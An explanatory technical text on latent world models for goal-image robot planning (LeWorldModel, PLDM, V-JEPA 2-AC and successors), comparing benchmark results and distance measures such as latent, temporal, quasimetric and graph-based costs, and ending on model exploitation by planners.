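DINO-WM avoids collapse by never training the encoder, so the encoder cannot drift towards giving every image the same output. It takes its latent states from DINOv2, an image model already trained on about 142 million images, and learns only the predictor. The fixed encoder cannot adapt to the task. It also describes each image with about 200 times as many tokens (lists of numbers) as LeWorldModel does, which makes planning slow.

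Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, train the encoder and predictor together in a system called Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model (PLDM). They add five terms to the prediction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{time-var}} + \delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{time-sim}} + \omega \mathcal{L}_{\text{IDM}} .$$

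The variance term penalises any latent number that barely changes from one recording to another, and its time-based version does the same for numbers that barely change within a recording. The covariance term penalises latent numbers that duplicate one another. A smoothness term keeps successive latent states close together. The last term requires a small network to recover the action from the latent states before and after it, which is impossible if the two are always the same. Someone must choose a weight for each term. The version Maes and colleagues tested had six weights, too many to search exhaustively, and its training was noisy.

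LeWorldModel replaces these terms with one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z) .$$

SIGReg measures how far a batch of latent states $Z$ is from a Gaussian cloud that spreads equally in every direction. Because this is difficult to test directly when each latent state has 192 numbers, SIGReg projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether the values along each one follow a standard bell curve. The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies this approach by showing that a distribution is Gaussian if all its projections are. If an encoder gave every image the same latent state, the values along each direction would form a single spike, which SIGReg would penalise heavily.

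Only $\lambda$ needs tuning, and Push-T success stayed above 80% for values from 0.01 to 0.2. When Maes and colleagues added image reconstruction to the training, success fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that reconstruction makes the model store visual details that don't help control. Even without reconstruction in training, the model kept the scene's general layout, since a decoder trained afterwards could redraw the scene from the 192 numbers.

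### How well LeWorldModel plans

LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Maes and colleagues report that it completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. The table gives the success rates that *Fast LeWorldModel* lists for four simulated tasks: Push-T, steering a dot through a door (Two-Room), positioning a two-jointed arm (Reacher), and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube).

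| World model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% |
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |

LeWorldModel's lead on Push-T may be smaller than it looks. In a separate comparison, Maes and colleagues report 92% for DINO-WM, and two other groups that ran LeWorldModel on the task got 89% and 90%. On Cube, DINO-WM may benefit from its encoder's much broader training.

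LeWorldModel trailed both other models only on Two-Room, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suspect that the scene varies too little for the latent states to form a Gaussian distribution in 192 dimensions. However, LeWorldModel's latent states encoded the dot's position as accurately as PLDM's did, so the problem may be in the predictor or the planner instead. The distance between latent states can also be a poor measure of progress, even when the states are accurate.

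The goals in these tests were close to the starting points. The evaluators took a starting image from a recording and, in most of the tasks, a goal image from 25 steps later in the same recording. They gave the agent 50 steps to reach it. This guarantees that the goal is reachable and resembles the training data, conditions that a user's own photograph might not meet.

The recordings also contain more guidance than the term "reward-free" suggests. The Push-T recordings come from experts, and the Reacher recordings come from a policy trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning method that maximises a reward. LeWorldModel is not given that reward, but it learns from the behaviour of a policy trained to maximise it.

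### When does planning beat a learned policy?

Sobal and colleagues deliberately varied the recordings, making 23 datasets in two navigation environments. They compared PLDM with five model-free methods, which learn to act from recordings without learning a world model. PLDM's planner differs slightly from LeWorldModel's. It adds up the distance to the goal over every step of the plan, and its search gives more weight to sequences with lower totals instead of keeping only the best ones.

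In the first environment, a dot must go through a door to get from one room to another. PLDM came last when trained on three million recorded steps that covered both rooms well. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a method that learns only how the world responds gains less from good trajectories than one that learns how to act. They then made a dataset of the same size in which every recording stayed inside one room, so none showed the dot going through the door.

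| Method | What it learns | Good recordings | No recording through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILP | To move in any direction of a latent space | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | One policy to set subgoals, another to reach them | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | A value function and a policy | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | Which goals are reachable from which states | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | To imitate recorded actions | 86.0% | 8.4% |
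| PLDM | A world model for planning | 79.6% | 34.4% |

The goal-conditioned policies failed, probably because they had only trained on goals in the same room. PLDM could still combine movements from its training data into a new route, but it failed about two times in three. HILP succeeded every time. It arranges its latent space so that the distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them, then learns to move in any given direction. Its perfect score makes it hard to credit planning alone for success with incomplete recordings, since a well-organised latent space helped more here.

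PLDM and HILP also did better than the other methods when the recordings lasted only 16 steps, although the longest crossings take about 90, and when the recorded dot moved at random and mostly stayed near its starting point. With only a few thousand recorded steps, PLDM succeeded almost half the time, whereas HILP needed much more data.

Planning had its clearest advantage in the second environment, a set of small mazes. Every method could solve a single fixed maze at least 97% of the time. When Sobal and colleagues trained the agents on a few layouts and tested them on new ones, only PLDM succeeded reliably, even after training on five mazes. A policy that has learned which way to turn in familiar mazes can be wrong in a new one, but a model of movement can carry over because a wall stops the dot in the same way wherever it stands.

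A planner can also be given a new objective without retraining. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of PLDM's planning cost so that the agent moved away from the given state. The agent could then escape a pursuer better than HILP could. The goal-conditioned policies could not attempt this task because they can only approach a state.

PLDM took 13.4 seconds to complete a 200-step episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL. All of these results come from simple navigation tasks, and Sobal and colleagues say they may not carry over to physical robots.

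### Planning on real robot arms

Assran and colleagues at Meta tested planning on real robot arms. Their system, V-JEPA 2-AC, learns in two stages because videos are plentiful and robot recordings are scarce. In the first stage, a billion-parameter encoder learned from over a million hours of video, mostly from the internet, by predicting the latent states of hidden parts of each clip. To prevent collapse, the researchers compared its predictions with the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

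This stage taught the encoder how things look and move, but nothing about a robot's commands. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. For each frame, the recordings gave the gripper's position, its rotation, and how far it was open. The researchers used the changes in these numbers as the actions. The recordings included both successes and failures, with no labels to tell them apart.

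The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, and collected no further recordings there. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 800 samples and 10 rounds, looked one action ahead, and replanned after every action. The table gives the average over both laboratories, with ten trials per task in each. The comparison policy, Octo, was pretrained on over a million robot recordings. Assran and colleagues trained it further by imitation and hindsight relabelling on the dataset their 62 hours came from.

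| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner did much better than Octo at most tasks that involved an object. The exact percentages are less reliable, since the arm did better at picking up and placing each object than at grasping it, even though grasping is the first part of picking up and placing. With so few trials, chance could explain some of this.

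Predicting latent states instead of images made planning practical. V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts latent states, took 16 seconds to choose each action. Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video, and it took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples as V-JEPA 2-AC. At that speed, picking up and placing one object would have taken more than an hour, and Cosmos never succeeded at that task.

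For picking and placing, the user had to supply two pictures besides the final goal image, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner worked towards the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10, and the final one for 4. A planner that looks one action ahead needs these intermediate pictures because the first movements of the task, such as reaching away from the tray to fetch a block, may not make the scene look more like the final picture.

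In the tray example, the extra pictures would partly replace the lifting bonus. Like the bonus, they mark progress, and a person has to think of them. They are safer because the planner moves on to the next picture after a fixed number of steps, so there is no benefit to holding the block above the tray forever.

The camera position also mattered because the model has to infer from the image which way a command will move the arm, and the robot's base is often out of view. The researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked for all their experiments. They add that a request in words would often be more natural than the goal image their planner requires.

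### Longer plans and faster searches

The main weakness of these planners is that they struggle with distant goals. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested earlier systems with goals 50 steps away instead of 25. LeWorldModel averaged 63% over the four simulated tasks, compared with the 86% its developers had reported at 25 steps. DINO-WM fell from 85% to 44%. Errors build up when a model feeds its predictions back into itself, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

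*Fast LeWorldModel* feeds fewer predictions back into the model. It predicts the results of the first action, the first two actions, and so on up to the whole sequence in parallel, each directly from the current latent state. This roughly halved planning time and raised average success at 25 steps from 85.8% to 90.5%. Longer distances remained difficult, and Jiang and colleagues measured average success of only 58.5% at 50 steps.

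*SAGE* (Cheng, Zhang and Wang, 2026) generates intermediate goals automatically, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC's users had to supply them as pictures. One network predicts a latent state that the agent should reach within the next 15 to 25 steps. Another proposes action sequences for reaching that state, and the search starts from these instead of random guesses. The world model, an unchanged LeWorldModel, then scores and refines the proposals. With goals 150 steps away, the success rate rose from 4.7% to 64.7% on Push-T and from 20.7% to 67.3% on Cube.

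Most of the gain on Push-T came from planning toward a generated subgoal, which is nearer than the final goal. Cheng and colleagues' planner succeeded 58.7% of the time when it scored random guesses against the subgoal, but 6.7% when it scored the learned proposals against the final goal. Carrying out the best proposal without search succeeded 16.0% of the time, so the world model also contributed a great deal.

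SAGE also completed whole episodes of LIBERO, a more realistic set of simulated household tasks, with success rates of 48.7% and 58.0% on two groups of tasks. LeWorldModel's ordinary planner never completed an episode. But SAGE's two networks learn from recordings of competent behaviour, and for LIBERO the researchers built an automatic controller to produce 10,000 recordings for each group. The main Push-T and Cube versions receive coordinates as well as images.

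A goal image is still, so it cannot show speed, but a planner needs to know whether a block is sliding to predict where it will stop. *FIRM-WM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the model's recurrent state into two parts. One part holds quantities that can be compared with the goal image, such as positions and joint angles. The other is a memory of 128 numbers for motion and contact, which the planner uses for prediction but leaves out of the planning cost.

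Wu and colleagues also changed the training data by resetting the simulator to recorded situations and trying different actions from each. A planner has to compare hundreds of possible actions from the same situation, but a recording shows only what followed from the action the agent took.

With about 3 million parameters, FIRM-WM planned 2 to 12 times faster than LeWorldModel. It did better on Two-Room (99% against 89%), Reacher (93% against 88%) and Cube (88% against 70%), but worse on Push-T (76% against 90%), where the agent stays in contact with the block for long periods. Training it requires the true positions of objects, a simulator that can return to an earlier situation, and a person to decide which quantities the goal involves. This is some of the same knowledge a designer needs to write a reward function, although the finished agent works from images and its own past actions.

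Other planners start their search from learned guesses. Jiang and colleagues train a small network to estimate which action leads from one latent state towards another, and centre the first round of the cross-entropy method on its estimates. This, together with training on the model's own predictions, raised average success at 25 steps to 96%.

Fu and colleagues train a policy and a world model together in a system called LeWAM, which samples plans from the policy and improves them by following the gradient of the planning cost. LeWAM averaged 93.5% over ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel, and produced plans about 32 times faster. With goals 100 steps away, it averaged 46.2% on four tasks, compared with LeWorldModel's 10.9%. Like SAGE, LeWAM receives the number of steps remaining to the goal, which a user with only a photograph would not know.

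An agent can therefore plan its way to a nearby goal image without a policy. But these gains on more distant goals come from adding learned guidance, which in LeWAM is a policy. Of the planners described here, only V-JEPA 2-AC has controlled real arms by planning. Fu and colleagues tested LeWAM on a physical robot, but they ran its policy directly, without planning. The policy succeeded in 33% of trials over three tasks, compared with 39% for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method.

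## How does the agent measure whether it is getting closer?

A goal image shows the one situation that counts as success, but most of the plans an agent considers end somewhere else, so the agent ranks them by how far from the goal they end. A goal-conditioned policy trained in imagination also depends on distance, because its reward rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. In both cases, distance replaces the lifting bonus from the tray example.

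Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, make the connection explicit. They start from the usual test of success, which is whether the agent is within some margin $\delta$ of the goal, and turn the same distance $d$ into a shaped reward:

$$\tilde r(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d(s,g)\le\delta,\\ -d(s,g) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Reaching the goal is still the best outcome under this reward, but the agent can get stuck wherever it would have to move away from the goal before reaching it. In a simulated maze, an agent trained on straight-line distance always learned to use a corridor at the top and never reached the goal. Trott and colleagues addressed this by running two attempts from the same start and rewarding each one for ending near the goal and far from where the other ended. The agent then found the goal in all five training runs.

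Two distance measures can both be zero at the goal but rank every other situation differently. If the planner's search always reached the goal, the choice between them wouldn't matter, because the best plan would end at zero under both. When the goal is too far away for any plan to reach, the agent carries out the plan that ends closest to it, and which plan that is depends on the measure. Choosing a distance measure therefore means choosing an objective for every goal at once.

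### Four measures of distance

The simplest measure compares the current image with the goal image pixel by pixel:

$$d_{\text{pixel}} = \lVert o - o_g \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the red block covers 400 pixels on a plain background. If it does not overlap its position in the goal image, about 800 pixels differ between the current image and the goal image, 400 where the block is and 400 where it should be. The count is the same whether the block is 5 cm from the tray or 50 cm. An arm that covers 10,000 pixels can change up to 20,000 of them, so the arm's position affects the count far more than the block's.

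The next two measures compare latent states. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the two lists of numbers, and the agent tries to maximise it. Squared latent distance also depends on their lengths, and the agent tries to minimise it:

$$\text{sim}_{\cos} = \frac{z \cdot z_g}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_g\rVert}, \qquad d_{\text{latent}} = \lVert z - z_g \rVert^2 .$$

LeWorldModel's planner measures closeness to the goal by squared distance in latent space. A good encoder might make the block count for more in this distance than it would in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, but nothing in LeWorldModel's training requires distances between latent states to reflect progress toward the goal.

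Temporal distance counts actions. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* defines it, for a world without randomness, as

$$d^\star(s,g) = \min\{\,T : \text{some sequence of } T \text{ actions leads from } s \text{ to } g\,\},$$

and sets it to infinity if no sequence does. Kaelbling's table of expected steps to each goal was an early version. An agent that knew $d^\star$ exactly would only need to look one action ahead, because from any state that can reach the goal, some action reduces the distance by one. In practice, the agent has to learn an approximation.

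### A wall between two nearby points

Suppose a dot moves on a grid, one square at a time, from $(-1,0)$ to a goal at $(1,0)$. A wall runs along $x=0$ with a single gap at $(0,5)$, so the shortest route goes up five squares, across two and down five. For simplicity, let the latent state be the dot's position, so that squared latent distance is squared straight-line distance.

| Steps taken | Position | Squared latent distance | Temporal distance |
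|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | (−1, 5) | 29 | 7 |
| 7 | (1, 5) | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | (1, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A planner that looks three steps ahead and minimises squared distance will keep the dot where it is, because moving towards the gap raises the cost from 4 to 13. The shortest plan that lowers the cost takes 11 steps and ends at $(1,1)$, where the cost is 1. With temporal distance, the same three-step planner heads for the gap at once, because the cost falls from 12 to 9.

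Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, tested a similar layout with images and a learned world model. With plain latent distance, the planner reached 21 of 25 goals in the room where it started but only 6 of 25 in the other room. They then trained a small network to adjust the latent states before the planner compared them. Training began with starting points close to the goal, where plain latent distance works well, and moved outwards. On successful routes, the network learned to give later images a lower cost than earlier ones. The planner then reached 24 of 25 goals in the other room, and its overall success rose from 54% to 98%. The adjusted distance also ranked positions better when the researchers moved the wall and the door. The method still needs a signal indicating whether an attempt reached the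 goal.

The same problem arises without walls. To pick up a block, a gripper may first have to move away from its position in the goal image. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner on 16 simulated manipulation tasks. The planner used the simulator to predict the results of its actions, and it scored plans by the true distance of the hand and the objects from their targets. With five-step plans, it succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead, but 41% when the target was twenty steps ahead. A planner using a learned world model succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so even perfect predictions and exact coordinates barely helped, because distance to the target was a poor measure of progress.

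Longer plans or nearer targets can also help. For distant goals, Alrasheed and colleagues' learned model succeeded in 30% of attempts with short plans and frequent replanning, 47% when its plans were long enough to reach the goal, and 76% when it worked through nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration.

### Learning distance from step counts

An agent can learn temporal distance from any sequence of states, because the sequence shows how many steps separate each pair. LEXA, the agent with separate explorer and achiever policies, takes these pairs from its achiever's imagined sequences. Mendonca and colleagues train a network $d_\omega$ to predict

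$$d_\omega(\hat e_t, \hat e_{t+k}) \approx \frac{k}{H},$$

where $\hat e_t$ is the world model's prediction of the encoded image at step $t$, and $H$ is the length of the imagined sequence. If $H$ were 15, the target for two states six steps apart would be 0.4. The achiever's reward is the negative of this distance.

These examples only include pairs of states at most $H$ steps apart, so the network's distance estimates for states farther apart could be meaningless. Mendonca and colleagues therefore add pairs taken from different sequences and label them with the maximum distance. This label is crude because two such states may be close, but the agent learned more slowly without these pairs.

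A step count also depends on who was acting. If a person takes 40 steps to move the block to the tray, pausing on the way, a network trained on that recording will learn a distance of about 40 even if 12 steps would be enough. The count is only an upper limit on the number of steps needed. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) distinguishes the temporal distance under the policy that collected the data from the optimal distance. LEXA's distance starts as the first kind and approaches the second as the achiever improves.

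Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, avoid predicting a number of steps and train only on order. From one recording, they take a state $z_t$, another state $k$ steps later and a third a further $\Delta$ steps on. They then minimise

$$\max\big(0,\; m + d_\theta(z_t, z_{t+k}) - d_\theta(z_t, z_{t+k+\Delta})\big),$$

which is zero once the later state is further from the first by at least a margin $m$. Both approaches need recordings with a time order but no task rewards.

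### Why the way back can be longer

Suppose the arm can push the red block off the table in five steps but cannot reach the floor. The temporal distance from the table to the floor is 5, and the distance back is infinite. Squared latent distance is the same in both directions, so it must be wrong in at least one. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* concludes more generally that no symmetric distance can represent temporal distance exactly when going from one state to another can take more steps than going back.

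Although the optimal temporal distance is not symmetric, it does obey the triangle inequality:

$$d^\star(s,g) \le d^\star(s,y) + d^\star(y,g).$$

The shortest route from $s$ to $g$ can't be longer than the shortest route from $s$ to $y$ followed by the shortest route from $y$ to $g$, because the combined route also leads from $s$ to $g$. Mathematicians call a distance that satisfies this triangle inequality, but need not be symmetric, a quasimetric. In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) proved that every optimal goal-reaching distance is a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric is the optimal distance in some environment.

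Step counts under an imperfect policy can violate the triangle inequality. A person might take 40 steps from A to C, but on other occasions take 5 from A to B and 6 from B to C, for a total of only 11. An agent whose distance must satisfy the inequality can infer from these recordings that C is at most 11 steps from A, even though nobody made the trip that quickly.

Wang and colleagues built a learning method on this idea. They use a network that can represent only quasimetrics and train it to make distances as large as possible, provided that no single recorded step is longer than its actual cost:

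$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[d_\theta(s,g)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_\theta(s,s') \le \text{cost of the step } s \to s' .$$

Wang and colleagues compare their method to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop moving when the shortest chain is taut, and the gap between them then equals that chain's length. In a small simulation of a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, their method was the only one tested that recovered the true distances accurately for many goals. Gravity makes the car's motion very asymmetric, and they credit the method's asymmetric distance for the result. Their derivation assumes that actions have no random effects.

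Many planners still use symmetric distances, which are the same from A to B as from B to A. Examples include Yu and Ye's distance and the two that later researchers tried on LeWorldModel in the Two-Room environment. Symmetry does little harm when a dot moves about an open room, since the dot can go back the way it came. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* and *Progress-JEPA* (2026) use directed distances instead.

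### Objects favour one distance, body poses another

The two variants of LEXA can be compared directly because they differ only in how they measure distance. The table gives their success rates on the same goal images.

| Domain | Temporal distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 37.5% | 6.0% |
| Bins | 69.4% | 45.8% |
| Four-legged robot | 31.4% | 56.1% |
| Walker | 36.7% | 73.1% |

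In the kitchen and the bins, an arm has to move objects. Cosine similarity rewards the agent for matching the whole image, and the easiest part to match is the arm, which the agent controls directly. The achiever therefore learned to position the arm correctly and neglect the objects. Temporal distance largely removes this incentive, because moving a kettle into place takes many more steps than moving the arm into place. The gap between the two measures was wider in the kitchen than in the bins, because the kitchen has more objects and they are harder to see than the coloured blocks in the bins.

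The tasks for the two walking robots involve no objects, and each goal is a body pose. Poses that look alike usually are alike, so cosine similarity already measures progress well. It is also available from the start of training, while the agent has to learn temporal distance from scratch. The opposite results in the two halves of the table show how much the goal specification depends on the distance metric. With the same goal images, changing the metric changed whether the agent took the kettle into account.

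### Why LeWorldModel gets lost in two rooms

LeWorldModel did surprisingly badly at Two-Room, its simplest task, in which it steers a dot through a door. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) traced the problem to the planning objective. The reproduction of the model used in the study reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Singh compared the latent distance between pairs of images with the true straight-line distance between the dots in them.

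| True distance | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance hardly rises once the dot is more than about 80 units from the goal, and beyond about 120 units it falls. Moving away from a distant goal can therefore lower the planner's cost, and 26 of the 37 failed attempts ended further from the goal than they began. Prediction error was not the main problem, since even 75 steps ahead it was only 19% of the error of a forecast in which nothing moved, and the planner planned at most 25 steps ahead. The latent states also contained the necessary information, since a linear formula could recover the dot's position from them almost perfectly.

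Singh then tried two other planning costs without changing the model. The first used the linear formula to convert latent states to positions and measured the distance between them. The second was a small network trained to predict the number of steps between two recorded images. The table shows success over 50 attempts with goals 100 steps away, for Singh's reproduction and for LeWorldModel's released weights.

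| Planning cost | Singh's reproduction | Original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between recovered positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned temporal cost | 98% | 34% |

The learned cost predicted straight-line distance less accurately than the linear formula, but on the reproduction it led to better plans because it reflected whether the wall was in the way. For points the same straight-line distance apart, the learned cost was 24% higher on average when the wall stood between them, while squared latent distance was 4% lower.

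With the original weights, the simple linear cost was clearly better than the learned cost. Singh first trained the learned cost on real images, but a planner applies it to predicted latent states, and the original model's predictions are less accurate. The learned cost's error was 74% larger on predicted states than on real ones. Training it on both reduced the difference to 11%, but the planner still succeeded in only 34% of attempts. A learned distance can therefore introduce its own errors. The linear cost partly avoids this problem, but it depends on known positions.

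These results come from one simple environment and four sets of weights, each from a single training run. Several training settings differed between the weights with useful distances and those without, so Singh can't say which setting mattered. Singh also suggests that planning got worse as prediction got better, but the figures fit this only loosely. The weights with the largest prediction error had the best planning score, 80%. The weights with the smallest error scored 26%, but that was still better than the original weights, whose error was in between.

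Yu and Ye's analysis helps explain why latent distance levels off. The average squared distance between two states depends on how much each varies and on how closely they vary together. LeWorldModel's training pushes its latent states towards a standard Gaussian distribution with 192 dimensions. If they followed it exactly, and the two states had a correlation of $\rho$ in every dimension, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z - z'\rVert^2 = 2 \cdot 192\,(1-\rho) = 384\,(1-\rho).$$

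For neighbouring images, $\rho$ is close to 1 and the distance is small. Once two images are far enough apart to be unrelated, $\rho$ is near 0 and the average can't rise any further. The square root of 384 is 19.6, close to the level at which Singh's distances flatten out. This calculation doesn't explain why the distances then fall.

The problem also occurs outside Two-Room. Yu and Ye replaced LeWorldModel's planning cost with their learned distance on four simulated tasks, and average success rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. The new network made the model only 1.6% larger. On the cube-moving task, success rose from 32% to 63%, but they also shortened the planner's horizon for that task. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) likewise changes only the cost of a plan's end point, keeping the world model and sampling method fixed.

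### Measuring along the data

You, Tao and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, that latent distance is reliable only close to the goal. In one Two-Room example, it ranked positions within 12 pixels of the goal almost perfectly, but over the whole room its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the true one. They suspect that the latent states lie on a curved surface, and that squared latent distance is misleading because it measures a straight line through the surrounding space, which can be short even when the route along the surface is long.

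Their Neighborhood Graph Cost estimates the length of the road. It takes a sample of latent states $v_1, \dots, v_N$ from the training images and links two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. It then computes the shortest path $D_{ij}$ between every pair through these links. To score a plan that ends at $q$ with the goal at $g$, the planner connects both to nearby points in the graph and takes the shortest total:

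$$C(q,g) = \min_{i,j}\big[\,\lVert q - v_i\rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j - g\rVert\,\big].$$

If $q$ and $g$ are neighbours, the planner uses the direct distance between them. The method needs no further training and no actions or time order, and it adds at most 7% to the time for one search.

You et al. also repeated the test with perfect predictions, which they got by running every candidate plan in the simulator. The table shows success at the longest distances they tried. The columns for perfect predictions come from a smaller set of 100 starts and goals.

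| Task and steps to goal | Latent distance | Graph distance | Latent distance, perfect predictions | Graph distance, perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, 75 | 27% | 95% | 19% | 100% |
| Reacher, 100 | 81% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Cube, 100 | 35% | 51% | 38% | 74% |
| Push-T, 100 | 13% | 28% | 13% | 36% |

With perfect predictions, the graph's advantage grew on all three tasks, so the graph was not only compensating for a poor world model. More search was not a substitute for the graph either. Trying four times as many candidate plans with latent distance improved results by at most 3.2 percentage points.

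The remaining failures are mostly on Cube and Push-T, where the agent must move an object by touching it. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the second can lift the cube. A graph that links similar images may treat these situations as neighbours. Its links also work in both directions, although the agent may be able to push an object one way but not pull it back.

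### When the arm outweighs the object

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) separate two faults in latent distance, which they call "range" and "focus". To measure range, they took pairs of neighbouring states and checked how often the state with the lower latent distance was actually nearer to the goal. In a medium-sized maze, it was nearer 99% of the time one short move from the goal, but only 59% of the time six moves away, where guessing would score 50%. Five other ways of representing images, including raw pixels and the V-JEPA 2 encoder, lost accuracy at about the same rate, and training LeWorldModel for longer barely helped. They conclude that comparing two whole images is a poor way to judge distance when there are walls between the places shown, whichever encoder the agent uses.

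Focus concerns what the distance responds to. In nine simulated tasks where a robot arm has to move an object, Sakib and colleagues changed the positions of the arm and the object separately. Moving only the hand by 5 cm raised the planning cost 2.6 to 14 times as much as moving only the object off target, to the edge of what the task counts as success. In the tray example, suppose the ratio is 5 and the block's error adds 1 to the planning cost. A plan that leaves the block just outside the tray but matches the arm's position in the photograph then has a planning cost of 1. Putting the block in the tray but stopping the arm 5 cm from that position has a planning cost of 5, so the planner chooses the plan that leaves the block outside.

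With this measure, the planner solved none of 72 test episodes on six of the object tasks, even with perfect predictions. The same latent states again contained the object's position, since a linear formula could recover it from them. But the robot, which filled about half of the picture, accounted for 72% to 79% of the squared distance.

A learned temporal distance also scored 0% on these six tasks, because it depended mostly on the arm's travel time. This seems to contradict LEXA's result in the kitchen, but differences between the two agents could explain it. LEXA learned its distance from its achiever's attempts and kept updating it, and the achiever also learned a value function that accounts for what happens after each imagined sequence ends. Sakib and colleagues' planner searched over short plans with a fixed distance. Temporal distance therefore only sometimes draws an agent's attention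 to objects.

The original cost worked much better with a nearby target. The planner solved 65 of the 72 episodes when it aimed for an image from 20 steps ahead in a demonstration of the same episode, instead of the goal image. By matching the arm's next recorded pose, it moved the object as the demonstrator had. A real user wouldn't have that demonstration, so a planner called Graph Anchors looks for suitable targets in the training data. It links recorded images into a graph, finds the shortest path to the goal and aims for an image a few moves along that path. For tasks with contact, it adds a penalty for switching between recordings, so that the path follows pushes that were actually recorded.

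Graph Anchors raised LeWorldModel's success from 13% to 85% in the medium maze, with goals 200 steps away, and from 5% to 71% on Push-T, with goals 150 steps away. Sakib and colleagues' own version of the Neighborhood Graph Cost reached only 11% on Push-T, because about two-thirds of the links on its paths moved the block more than 15 pixels. Graph Anchors improved success less on Cube, from 19% to 39%, because following a recorded route doesn't help much if the gripper misses the cube. The method also needs recordings that cover the route, and a person has to choose between its settings for navigation and for contact.

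### The choices inside the metric

Researchers have automated the measurement of progress so that it doesn't have to be designed again for each new goal. Popov and colleagues wrote rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking a Lego brick, but these worked only for that task. A network that learns temporal distance from recordings can learn that the gripper has to reach the block before the block reaches the tray, and the same network works for every goal. Unlike temporal distance, the Neighborhood Graph Cost doesn't need the order of the recorded images.

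It is now harder to see how much weight each part of the scene gets. Anyone could find Popov and colleagues' grasping reward in the code and change it. Sakib and colleagues had to run a separate experiment to discover that the position of a hand counted up to 14 times as much as the position of the object, a weighting nobody had chosen. Temporal distance also involves a choice, because it treats the fastest route as the best one, whatever else happens along the way.

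The designer still has to make some of these choices. Yu and Ye tried adding up the distance to the goal over a whole plan instead of only over its last predicted states. This slightly improved results in one navigation task but reduced success on Cube from 63% to 4%. They explain that the gripper's approach to the cube looks far from the goal, so the planner avoids it. The simulated arms learned not to touch the box in the same way when Andrychowicz and colleagues based the reward on distance to the goal.

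Fixing the metric can require the same knowledge as writing a reward by hand. Singh's linear cost depends on known positions. The best learned cost that Sakib and colleagues tried on the object tasks measured the distance from hand to object before contact and from object to goal afterwards. This is similar to the sequence of rewards that Popov and colleagues wrote by hand. With this cost, the agent succeeded 68% of the time when predictions were perfect and almost never when it used the learned world model.

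## What happens when the learned world model is wrong?

A good distance measure picks out the predicted outcome closest to the goal, but the prediction can be wrong. An agent that chose plans at random would run into the model's errors only by chance. A planner searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome, and a plan may rank first because it works or because its predicted outcome is better than its real one. Researchers call it model exploitation when an agent prefers a plan because of such an error.

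### A shortcut that exists only in the model

Suppose a wheeled robot has to reach the far side of a storeroom. It can take a corridor, which works 90% of the time, or squeeze through a gap between two shelves, which works 20% of the time. The model correctly predicts 90% for the corridor, which appears often in its training recordings, but predicts 95% for the gap, which rarely appears in them. The planner therefore chooses the gap, and the robot has a 20% chance of arriving instead of 90%.

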